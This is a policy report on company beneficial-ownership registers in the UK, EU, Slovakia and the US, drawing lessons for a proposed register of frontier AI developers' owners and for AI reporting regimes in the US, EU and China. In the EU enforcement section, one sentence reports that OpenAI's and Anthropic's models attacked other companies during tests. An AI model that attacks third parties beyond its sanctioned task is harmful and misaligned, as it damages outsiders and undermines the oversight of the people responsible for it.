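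These checks should stop the use of invented names and make it much harder to use a stranger's name, as Brewer did. But they establish only that a person is who they claim to be, so a nominee who agrees to pose as the owner of someone else's company can pass them with his own passport.

### Registers in which a professional checks the owners

The UK tried a stricter approach for foreign companies that own British land. Parliament passed the law in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Register of Overseas Entities opened that August. A regulated professional in the UK, usually a lawyer or accountant, must verify the owners before the entity files. An entity that fails to register generally can't sell or mortgage its property. Even so, only about 19,500 of an estimated 32,400 entities, or 60 percent, had registered by the deadline of January 31, 2023.

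Gaps in the law hid more owners than late filing did. Arun Advani, Cesar Poux, Anna Powell-Smith and Andy Summers matched the register against land records in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023). For about 70 percent of the roughly 152,000 properties held through foreign companies, essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public. They attributed 87 percent of those cases to the way Parliament wrote the law, and the rest to owners who broke it. Trusts were the largest gap, because the public could see the name of a professional trustee but not who benefited from the trust. Since August 2025 people have been able to apply for that information.

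An AI developer that named a fund's manager but not the investors behind the fund could leave a similar gap without breaking the law.

Slovakia's register is probably the best example of a small one that worked. Since 2017, firms that take substantial public money have had to register their beneficial owners. A lawyer, notary, bank, auditor or tax adviser must verify the owners, explain in writing how they reached their conclusion, and share liability if it is wrong. If someone brings a well-founded challenge, the firm has to prove to a court that its entry is correct.

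In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International noticed that this register listed Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, as a beneficial owner of the Slovak subsidiaries of Agrofert, his conglomerate. Babiš had moved Agrofert into trusts the year before to comply with a Czech law on conflicts of interest. Transparency International's Czech branch filed complaints, and a European Commission audit later concluded that Babiš still controlled the trusts and had a conflict of interest over EU subsidies.

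Agrofert was a huge, well-known company, and its founder's identity was public knowledge. The Slovak filing was still valuable because a professional with something to lose had examined the trust documents and reached a conclusion that Babiš disputed. This case resembles that of a large AI developer much more than cases involving anonymous shell companies do.

The quality of verification depends on the professional doing it, however. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants seeking untraceable companies and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that form companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth they asked for none. A register that relies on such firms to check owners needs a way to punish those that fail to do so.

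### The European Union's retreat from open access

EU law first required national ownership registers in 2015, with access for officials, banks and anyone who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 directive opened them to the public. In the 2021 OpenLux investigation, *Le Monde* and other newspapers downloaded the records of about 140,000 companies from Luxembourg's register and searched them for politicians, criminals and tax avoiders. Transparency International examined the same data and found that most of the country's private investment funds had named no beneficial owner.

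The EU's Court of Justice ended the requirement of open access on November 22, 2022. The company Sovim and an individual known as WM had sued Luxembourg's registry over the publication of owners' details. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion on owners' privacy, but ruled that giving the whole public access went further than was strictly necessary, since people could build a profile of an owner's wealth and investments and pass it on. The EU had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define as a test for access, but the judges ruled that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. They also said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest.

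Luxembourg took its register offline the same day, and the Netherlands, Austria and several others soon restricted theirs. Latvia and Estonia left theirs open. For the next few years, whether a journalist could see an entry depended heavily on the country. Ireland's 2023 rules were among the strictest. Applicants had to be working against money laundering or terrorist financing, and had to show that the company either was connected to someone convicted of those crimes or held assets in a high-risk country. The condition makes little sense for investigators, who usually need the owner's name to find out whether such a connection exists.

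Directive 2024/1640 replaced this patchwork with common rules, which member states had to adopt by July 10, 2026. Journalists, academics and civil society groups whose work relates to money laundering no longer need to justify each search. Registries should normally answer a first application within 12 working days. Once one country has recognised an applicant's legitimate interest, other member states should accept it. The registries must not tell a company's owners that a journalist has looked them up.

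The ruling protects individuals, because the rights to privacy and data protection mostly belong to people. It would apply much less to a list on which nearly every owner was a company, fund or foundation, as would be the case for OpenAI. Access under the directive is also tied to money laundering, so a researcher studying which governments had invested in an AI laboratory might not qualify.

### The American register

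The United States started later and built a confidential database. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) in January 2021, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required companies to report their beneficial owners and the people who filed the papers to create them. Companies had to give each person's name, date of birth, address and identity document. They could begin filing on January 1, 2024, and most existing companies had until January 1, 2025.

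Two federal courts blocked the US beneficial-ownership reporting rule, one on December 3, 2024, less than a month before the main filing deadline, and the other in January. By mid-February the Supreme Court had lifted the first order and the second court had suspended its own, so companies were again required to file. About two weeks later, on March 2, the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies or citizens for failing to file. An interim rule of March 26, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), then exempted them altogether.

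FinCEN had expected about 32.6 million companies to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In June another GAO audit, *Illicit Finance* (2026), counted about 16.4 million reports in the database as of March. That is about half the expected number, though the share of companies that filed may be lower if some reports were updates or corrections. This is a respectable result given that the law was suspended for most of the final month before the deadline. Still, millions of companies did not report, presumably including most of those whose owners had something to hide.

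Many of the companies that did file found the process confusing. According to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026), FinCEN's help centre had opened more than 355,000 enquiries by the end of 2025. FinCEN's list of common questions had grown to more than 120 and been revised 15 times. Some people asked whether their company had to report, and officials would explain the rules only in general terms. Swindlers exploited the confusion by posing as a government body and demanding information or money.

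In 2024, FinCEN began a pilot programme that gave six law enforcement agencies access to the database. Their searches rose until September 2024, dropped in October, and mostly stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule, but searches fell two months before any court blocked the law nationwide, so the lawsuits can't explain that drop. The Postal Inspection Service and the tax authorities' criminal investigators left the pilot in mid-2025, and the FBI's agreement lapsed in February 2026.

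Another 22 federal agencies had asked for access by August 2025. GAO found that by the end of March 2026 only one of them had an agreement in force, the Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which helps review foreign investments for national security risks. It was a sensible office to admit first, and it would be an obvious user of an AI ownership register too. Of the 104 FinCEN staff and contractors with access to the database, 65 ran the system or answered the public's questions, and 8 used it to investigate possible violations.

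The database therefore never got a proper trial. When the Treasury decided that it wasn't useful enough, it was half full, and most of the agencies that wanted to use it were still waiting for permission.

### What remains of the American register

Companies formed abroad must still report their foreign owners if they are registered to do business in a US state. Such a company must file even if all its beneficial owners are American, but its report names none of them, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains.

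It isn't clear how many foreign companies the interim rule covers. GAO's May report says FinCEN expected about 20,000 to comply in the first year, while its June report says the rule left about 124,000 covered. Perhaps the smaller number allows for widespread non-compliance. About 15,000 had filed, which is 75 percent of the lower figure but only 12 percent of the higher one. It should be easier to establish which companies belong on a register of large AI developers, since anyone who follows the industry could name most of them.

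A foreign owner can avoid reporting by forming an American company. Commenters pointed this out before the Treasury made the exemption permanent, but FinCEN left the gap open, according to Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026). FinCEN relied instead on banks' checks of their customers and on existing law enforcement powers. The gap is very large because, in most cases, a foreigner can form an American company as easily as an American can.

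State records don't fill this gap. GAO found that only three states and Washington, D.C., collected information on a corporation's shareholders in periodic reports. Alaska comes closest to the proposed AI rule. Every two years, its corporations must name anyone who holds 5 percent or more of their shares. Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, asks a corporation to name at least one director or officer, and does not ask a limited liability company (LLC) to name its members or managers.

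New York's attempt to build its own register for LLCs should worry anyone drafting an AI law, because a federal regulator was able to narrow it. The state's LLC Transparency Act borrowed the CTA's definition of a reporting company, including any later changes FinCEN made by regulation, so when FinCEN exempted American companies, it also exempted them from New York's law. When the act took effect on January 1, 2026, it covered only LLCs formed under the law of another country.

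### Treasury's reasons and the critics' answer

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026. In the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting burdensome for millions of law-abiding business owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security. The CTA let him exempt a class of companies if he found that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed to the exemption, as the law required.

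Reporting placed a real burden on companies. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report and one with a complex structure about $2,600. It expected the first-year cost across all companies to be about $22.7 billion, or an average of $700 each. Nearly all of these companies are honest small businesses, and a typical one has no information that would help the police. The Treasury also pointed out that banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers.

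GAO was not persuaded, because the interim rule contained no analysis to support its claim that domestic reports would not be highly useful. Treasury's own 2024 risk assessment had described the lack of timely ownership information as the most significant gap in the country's defences against money laundering. The bank rule doesn't collect ownership information when a company is created, and some transactions never go through a bank that has to follow it. GAO recommended that FinCEN at least identify ways to deal with the risk, but FinCEN rejected the recommendation.

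*Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association as saying that the exemption would make it harder to tell criminals' shell companies from legitimate businesses. The coalition also expected trouble with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force had raised its rating of American ownership transparency in 2024 because of the Corporate Transparency Act.

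On the whole, the critics are more persuasive. The Treasury's point about cost is a good reason to exempt small businesses such as a plumber's, and perhaps to simplify the form for everyone else, but not to exempt companies with no employees, no premises and an owner abroad, which the law was meant to cover. The critics have much less evidence that the database had helped solve crimes, though there had been little opportunity for it to do so.

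The Treasury's reasoning about the burden on small businesses barely applies to AI developers. Only a short form is required, and perhaps ten companies would have to file it, each of which has spent $1 billion on AI.

### Deleting the records

FinCEN also plans to delete what American companies and citizens have already reported, by searching its database once for records linked to, for example, a US passport or driving licence. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN will not delete information about US persons in filings made after February 10, 2027, so companies that still report have a good reason to leave their American owners off the form.

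The Treasury OIG explains that the CTA requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, partly to stop FinCEN from deleting reports. They claim the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. FinCEN could reply that those rules don't cover reports it no longer has authority to collect. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* adds that it was unclear whether the deletion had already started.

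Two county prosecutors, in Minnesota and Arizona, brought a separate suit in November. According to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*, they argue that the records have to exist before anyone needs them, because the police can't know in advance which companies will matter. CBS also reports that in March 2025 a comedian begged Elon Musk to get the law scrapped, Musk answered that he could look into it, and the Treasury stopped enforcing it against Americans a day later. The timing may be a coincidence, as the Treasury did not answer CBS's questions about whether Musk had contacted it. But Musk controls a frontier developer and has been close to the government, and an AI ownership register would cover people with that kind of access.

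Cost is an especially weak argument for the deletion, because companies have already paid to file and keeping the records costs them nothing. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) reports that the entire final rule was expected to save only about $233,000 in its first year beyond the interim rule's savings. Privacy is a better argument, since a database of 16 million reports with home addresses and passport numbers is a tempting target for hackers.

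### Effects on crime and investment

Money launderers don't report their turnover, so researchers have mostly studied something they can count, such as property purchases.

The UK's register of overseas entities is one of the better test cases. *The End of Londongrad?* (2023), by Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi, uses land records to compare property purchases by companies based in tax havens with purchases by companies from other countries, before and after the government announced the register. Purchases by the tax-haven companies fell relative to the rest. Some buyers may have bought through a British company or in their own names instead, which would improve transparency but wouldn't keep dirty money out of London. The announcement also came just as the UK was imposing sanctions on Russian oligarchs, who liked to use companies in tax havens, so the comparison can't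 fully separate the two effects.

American evidence is mixed. In 2016 FinCEN began to require title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage, first in Manhattan and Miami and later in other areas. *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (2018), by Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala, compared affected counties with others and estimated that cash purchases by companies dropped by about 70 percent. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi examined the same policy in 2022 and found no clear effect. They suggested that buyers had little to fear because the authorities did little to verify the reports or punish false reporting.

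If both studies are right, a likely explanation for their different findings is the difference in enforcement. The British register was public, required a professional to verify the owners, and carried the threat of a freeze on the property. Under the American orders, an unverified name went into a confidential database. But the two policies differed in many other ways, and two cases are far too few to settle the matter.

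This evidence is a weak guide to how a register would affect investment in AI. A property buyer who wants anonymity can choose a house in Dubai over a flat in Mayfair, but an investor who wants 5 percent of OpenAI has no close substitute and would probably accept being named.

### What carries over to a list of ten firms

Most of the failures came from the number of companies involved. Anyone could register a British company for £12, and Companies House could not properly examine millions of them. An official who spent two weeks on each AI developer's filing would finish ten in 20 weeks, but would need more than 600,000 years to give the same care to the 16.4 million reports in FinCEN's database. A frontier developer also has employees, data centres and lenders, so it can't dissolve itself and start again under a new name to avoid scrutiny.

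Verifying identities would therefore help in fewer cases than it does in Britain. It would matter for individuals and newly formed, little-known funds, but not for established investors such as SoftBank and Microsoft. The Slovak approach would be more useful. It requires an outside lawyer or auditor to confirm who owns what, explain the conclusion in writing and accept some liability for errors. A developer of this size already pays lawyers and auditors to examine its shareholder records.

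The duty to correct a filing can be applied to AI developers almost unchanged, since a private developer's ownership can shift with every funding round. Both the FRONTIER Act and New York's law include this duty. The British experience suggests that it achieves little unless an official can also question an entry and require an answer, and the FRONTIER Act gives no official that power. Congress could copy the British registrar's powers while letting the developer keep operating until the dispute is settled.

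Machine-readable records would matter less than they did to Global Witness, because one person could read all ten filings in a morning. Consistent identification would still be useful, because an investor may hold its stake in each developer through a fund with a slightly different name. A standard code for each owner, such as the 20-character legal entity identifier that banks already use, would make the connection obvious and the filings easier to compare with securities reports and other official records. Denmark does something similar for individuals by checking its company register against its population register. Officials should also keep the old versions of each statement, because overwriting them would destroy the history that the five-year look-back is supposed to provide.

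The CTA required three senior officials to agree before exempting anyone, but all three served the same president, and they exempted more than 99 percent of the companies. An Under Secretary who disliked the AI registry could likewise try to raise the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds until nobody had to file, although the bill's instruction to cover the developers that present catastrophic risk would give a court some grounds to object. It would be safer to cap how far the thresholds could rise without a vote in Congress. Congress should also specify how long the government must keep the statements and which agencies receive them automatically, so that none has to wait two years for an access agreement.

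It is hard to tell from a register who owns an investment fund, and covering fewer firms would not make this easier. A fund with many investors can truthfully report that nobody owns enough of it to count as a beneficial owner, as most of Luxembourg's private funds appear to have done. The CTA exempted many pooled investment funds from the start, so it never dealt with this problem either. The Managed Funds Association, which represents fund managers, told FinCEN that requiring these funds to report would be a burden without helping law enforcement. That may well be true for money laundering, but an AI register that copied the exemption would miss much of the money invested in private developers.

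## What have governments learned from the AI registries and reporting duties already tried?

Governments have tried at least three ways of making AI developers report to them, and none covered who owned the developers. The United States required reports on very large training runs from early 2024 until January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify it of their most powerful models, and China requires a filing for most AI services offered to its public. All three suggest that governments can get this kind of information, but they give less reason to expect that the public will see much of it.

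| | US executive order | EU AI Act | China's filing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations or holding very large computing clusters | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 operations | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion |
| Subject of a report | A company's models and clusters | One model | One algorithm or service |
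| Shareholders named | No | No | No |
| Published | Nothing | A list of models, in theory | Names of services and the companies that filed them |
| Legal basis | An order under an existing statute | An EU regulation | Agency rules |
| Status in December 2026 | Ended January 2025 | In force since August 2025 | In force since March 2022, and growing |

### The American reporting duty

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024). That act dates from the Korean War and lets the government survey companies about whether American industry can meet defence needs. By using it, Biden did not have to ask Congress for a new law. Critics thought an act about industrial capacity was a poor basis for supervising AI, and no court had settled the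 question when the order ended.

Developers had to report on their training activities, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Barker's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting From Companies* describes the order as seeking reports on the "use, ownership, and development" of models and clusters. Ownership here meant who had the model or the machines, so a developer could answer fully without mentioning its investors.

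In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the Bureau would then have sent follow-up questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

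The proposal also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. But chips rarely run at full speed in training. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second might have a theoretical maximum of 10^15, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. A company with 29,000 of these chips could train a frontier model in a hundred days, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

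The proposal was better designed than the laws of 2026 in one respect, because it had no revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, which those laws would probably miss, would have had to tell the government about a planned training run above 10^26 operations. But the proposal covered only US persons and entities, as Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* notes, so a Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report anything.

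It is hard to tell what the government learned from the scheme. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and the Bureau ran a pilot survey that year, but neither named the companies that answered. Under the act, survey answers are generally kept secret if the company asks. By most outside estimates, no released model had clearly passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so any reports probably covered mainly plans and computing clusters.

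President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Bureau had finished its rule. The reporting duty ended with the order. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the department still had the power to send out surveys, although Trump did not want it to.

A final rule might have survived a little longer, since an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing one. But the Treasury's interim rule cut back ownership reporting so quickly that the extra time might have been short. Duties written into a statute, as in the FRONTIER Act and the New York law, are considerably safer than those in Biden's order because a new president could not cancel them with a signature.

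### The EU's notifications and its missing list

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

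The Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) puts the floor for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations. A new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would exceed that floor and carry some documentation duties, but its developer would have no automatic duty to notify. A notification must show that the model meets the test for notifying, but it does not cover the company's shareholders.

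The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began.

There may be a good reason for the delay. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, so a list published today could have large gaps. A company can also argue that its model is not a systemic risk despite its size. Confidentiality can't explain much of the delay, because developers advertise these models publicly. The more likely problem is that Article 52 sets no date for the first list. An American statute could avoid this by requiring the first list within, say, 30 days of the filing deadline.

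The European Commission publishes lists of the signatories to two AI codes, but signing is optional, so neither list can replace the missing registry. The signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the list for the other code, on labelling AI-generated content, was published on July 31, 2026 with more than 180 organisations. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code for general-purpose models, but the AI Act still binds it.

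The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and was adding 38 people to its AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

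The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its information requests, and a request does not mean it has found that a company broke the law. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two recipients, after both had admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

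The EU could start enforcing its rules without a public list because officials knew whom to write to. The lack of a public list mainly hurts outsiders such as researchers and rival companies, who cannot check whether a particular model is listed and so cannot point out that one is missing.

The requests also show that a regulator can do much more with a developer's address when it can require the developer to answer questions. If the answer is inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary only the address, without either power.

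### What Chinese companies file

China has by far the most experience with registering AI, although it registers services rather than developers. Its first system began in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. A company had to file within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

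The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the first 30 filings that August. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found almost nothing useful in them. The entry for the "hot search" feature on Weibo, a social media site, gave a formula that any user could have guessed. The algorithm added up measures of search, discussion and sharing, and multiplied the total by a measure of interaction.

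The regulator received a good deal more than it published. In the registry's user manual, Sheehan and Du found screenshots of forms with fields for the name and source of every data set used in training, and for a security self-assessment. Companies did not have to hand over their code, although some observers had assumed they did.

Officials may have struggled to understand the material. Sheehan and Du cite a report that employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator. A list of shareholders is much easier to read, so a small American office could probably handle ownership filings without hiring engineers.

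China then reused the system for newer technology, with rules on synthetic media in late 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the registry "regulatory scaffolding" that made each later regulation easier to build. Supporters of an American registry can argue that a simple list of developers would give Congress something to build on, and opponents can object to it for the same reason.

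In China, companies do the filing, but each entry covers a service, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023). One model can therefore appear several times. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and again for its business customers, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Other models may not appear at all. China's *Interim Measures* on generative AI (2023) do not apply to a company that develops the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory would not have to file anything for a model it used only in-house, even if it was the laboratory's best.

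### From registration to something like a licence

The generative AI rules repeated the 2022 filing requirement in almost the same words, but the regulator applied it very differently. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process in 2024. They said the original algorithm filing was mostly a formality, but the regulator had added a second, parallel filing for chatbots and other public services. For this one, a company submitted its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gave officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials didn't like the answers, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes repeatedly.

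Scholars disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang noted that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration as a licence by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews in Bit Wise mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots, though the lawyers also said the process kept changing and varied between companies.

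This is the best real example of how an official could use a filing requirement to hold up a developer. That is much less likely to happen under the FRONTIER Act, because American developers have far better access to the courts than Chinese ones do. Congress could still easily rule it out by providing that a statement takes effect on the day the developer submits it.

### What outsiders have learned from the Chinese lists

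China's generative AI registry has grown quickly, from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by October 31, 2026, plus 955 applications that run on another service's registered model. These figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

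The system rests on agency rules, which give it a legal basis not much firmer than that of Biden's order. It has lasted because the same government is still in power and still finds it useful.

A published entry for a generative AI service gives little more than the model's name, the company that filed it, the province and a registration number, but the entries are still useful to researchers. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the generative AI list with the older one for synthetic media and counted 3,739 entries from roughly 2,000 companies as of April 2025. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so the number of filings is a poor guide to which companies have the best models.

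Trivium's work on ownership is the most relevant to an American registry. Trivium estimated that companies or institutions with ties to the state had filed about 22 percent of the entries, and that foreign companies had filed 0.5 percent. The registry contained neither figure, so Trivium had to look up the companies in other Chinese state databases. It did this mostly by automated searches and checked only a sample of the results.

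The 22 percent figure is also rather imprecise. It includes companies in which a state-backed fund had a small minority stake, but Trivium counted ByteDance as private, although a government-backed investor holds a board seat at its main Beijing subsidiary. Trivium acknowledged that others would classify ByteDance differently. If the registry had listed shareholders' names and the size of their stakes, readers could have applied their own definition.

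An American researcher could not repeat even this exercise for private developers. Chinese company records list shareholders, so a researcher can start tracing owners from a company's name, but Delaware's records do not list them. If the government published only the names of the developers that had filed, researchers would have no public ownership records to match them against, and most people would learn nothing new from the list. The case for publishing the owners, or at least for letting approved researchers see them, is therefore stronger in the United States than in China.

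Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found a different problem. The entries cover families of models and rarely individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry, although it was R1 that drew the world's attention in January 2025. Companies were supposed to update their filings, but few did. Someone relying on the registry would have missed most of the year's progress. New versions matter less to a register of companies, but it will also become outdated if developers don't report new investors.

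Local governments have also distorted the numbers by paying for filings. Qian found that dozens of cities offered between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing, or roughly $70,000 to $700,000, and that one Shanghai district had raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million. Some companies probably filed services they would not have filed otherwise. American developers would have the opposite incentive, since they would pay a fee and might have to reveal investors who preferred privacy, so a regulator should expect too few filings.

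A Chinese rule that might be worth copying requires an app that uses a registered model to display the model's name and registration number in a prominent place or on its product page, so customers can check it against the public list. The American laws have no equivalent. Giving each developer a registration number, and requiring companies to show it wherever they offer the developer's models, would cost almost nothing and would let business customers notice when a number is missing.

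## How would a missing or false filing be discovered?

Registry staff would have to find developers that should have filed but did not, and check that the owners named in a filing are the real ones. Finding a missing developer should usually be easier, because the FRONTIER Act requires only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI to register, and few companies of that size go unnoticed. A false list of owners would be much harder to catch, because the bill gives nobody at the registry the right to see a developer's shareholder records.

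### What the Under Secretary could demand

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act grants no power to subpoena documents, question witnesses or inspect premises to check a disclosure statement. Each developer must name a contact "responsible for receiving inquiries", but the bill does not require the contact to answer them.

The Under Secretary would get more information about safety. A large frontier developer must provide its annual audit report on request, with redactions. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months, must also provide the full assessment by its independent verification organisation and the supporting materials. But these reviewers would be examining how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so they would have no reason to check the share register.

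Congress could close much of this gap by adding one sentence to the bill that requires the annual auditor to check the disclosure statement too. The audit requirement covers the same companies as the registry. The bill already gives the auditor access to the records and staff it needs, and bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

The Justice Department has stronger tools but needs a reason to use them. If the Attorney General sued a developer for failing to file, government lawyers could demand documents through the court, but they would first need enough facts to support a complaint. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a grand jury could subpoena the share records behind a suspected false filing. Prosecutors are unlikely to seek such a subpoena just because a list of owners looks short.

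New York is somewhat better placed to discover a missing or false filing. The DFS office decides what information the statement must contain, so it could probably ask for supporting documents. The state's Attorney General can also subpoena a business suspected of persistent illegality.

The federal bill appropriates no money either. The Under Secretary must charge developers enough to cover the cost of the registry, which presumably includes pursuing those that don't file. But no fees would arrive until the first filings, at least a year after enactment, and someone has to design the form and hire staff before then. The bill also doesn't authorize the Under Secretary to spend the fees. By default, a federal agency must pay what it collects into the Treasury and cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it. The sums are small. Five investigators at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $1.25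 million a year, or $125,000 for each of ten developers.

### Signs of an unregistered developer

To show that a company should have registered, an official would need evidence of its training compute, AI spending and revenue, and no single source covers all three.

| Signal | Who holds the data | Could the Under Secretary get it? | Who might slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases and compute estimates | Anyone can see them | Yes | A developer that keeps its model in-house |
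| Chip sales and cloud rentals | Chip makers and cloud companies | Some export records, perhaps; otherwise no | A developer that rents from several providers |
| Data-centre power | Utilities and permit offices | Permits, yes; electricity bills, no | A tenant in a shared building |
| Fundraising notices | The SEC | Yes, free online | A developer with a rich parent or foreign investors |
| Employees | The developer's own staff | Only if they come forward | A developer whose staff fear losing their jobs |
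| Customers | Businesses that buy access | Only if they complain | A developer with no outside users |

### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, looks for large models among recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. When developers have disclosed enough, it calculates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of training. Its data are free, and the registrar would need no legal power to use them.

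Epoch AI does not appear to have published a count of developers above 10^26 operations. Its last published data, a mid-2025 table of models, put only two developers above the line: xAI, with Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. The table has no figure for several other candidates, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the true number of developers is surely higher by now. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above the line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. If each developer had trained three of the 30, there would be ten developers.

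These estimates have become harder to make. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers have probably carried out larger runs but kept the details secret.

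When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, so an average error would put the true figure as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26. An official could not have used this estimate to tell whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model. The errors are larger for efficient developers, and the estimate for DeepSeek's V2 model was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up most of the leading models.

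Compute and ability are only loosely connected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model but which evaluators did not find markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A strong benchmark result therefore justifies little more than asking a developer about its compute.

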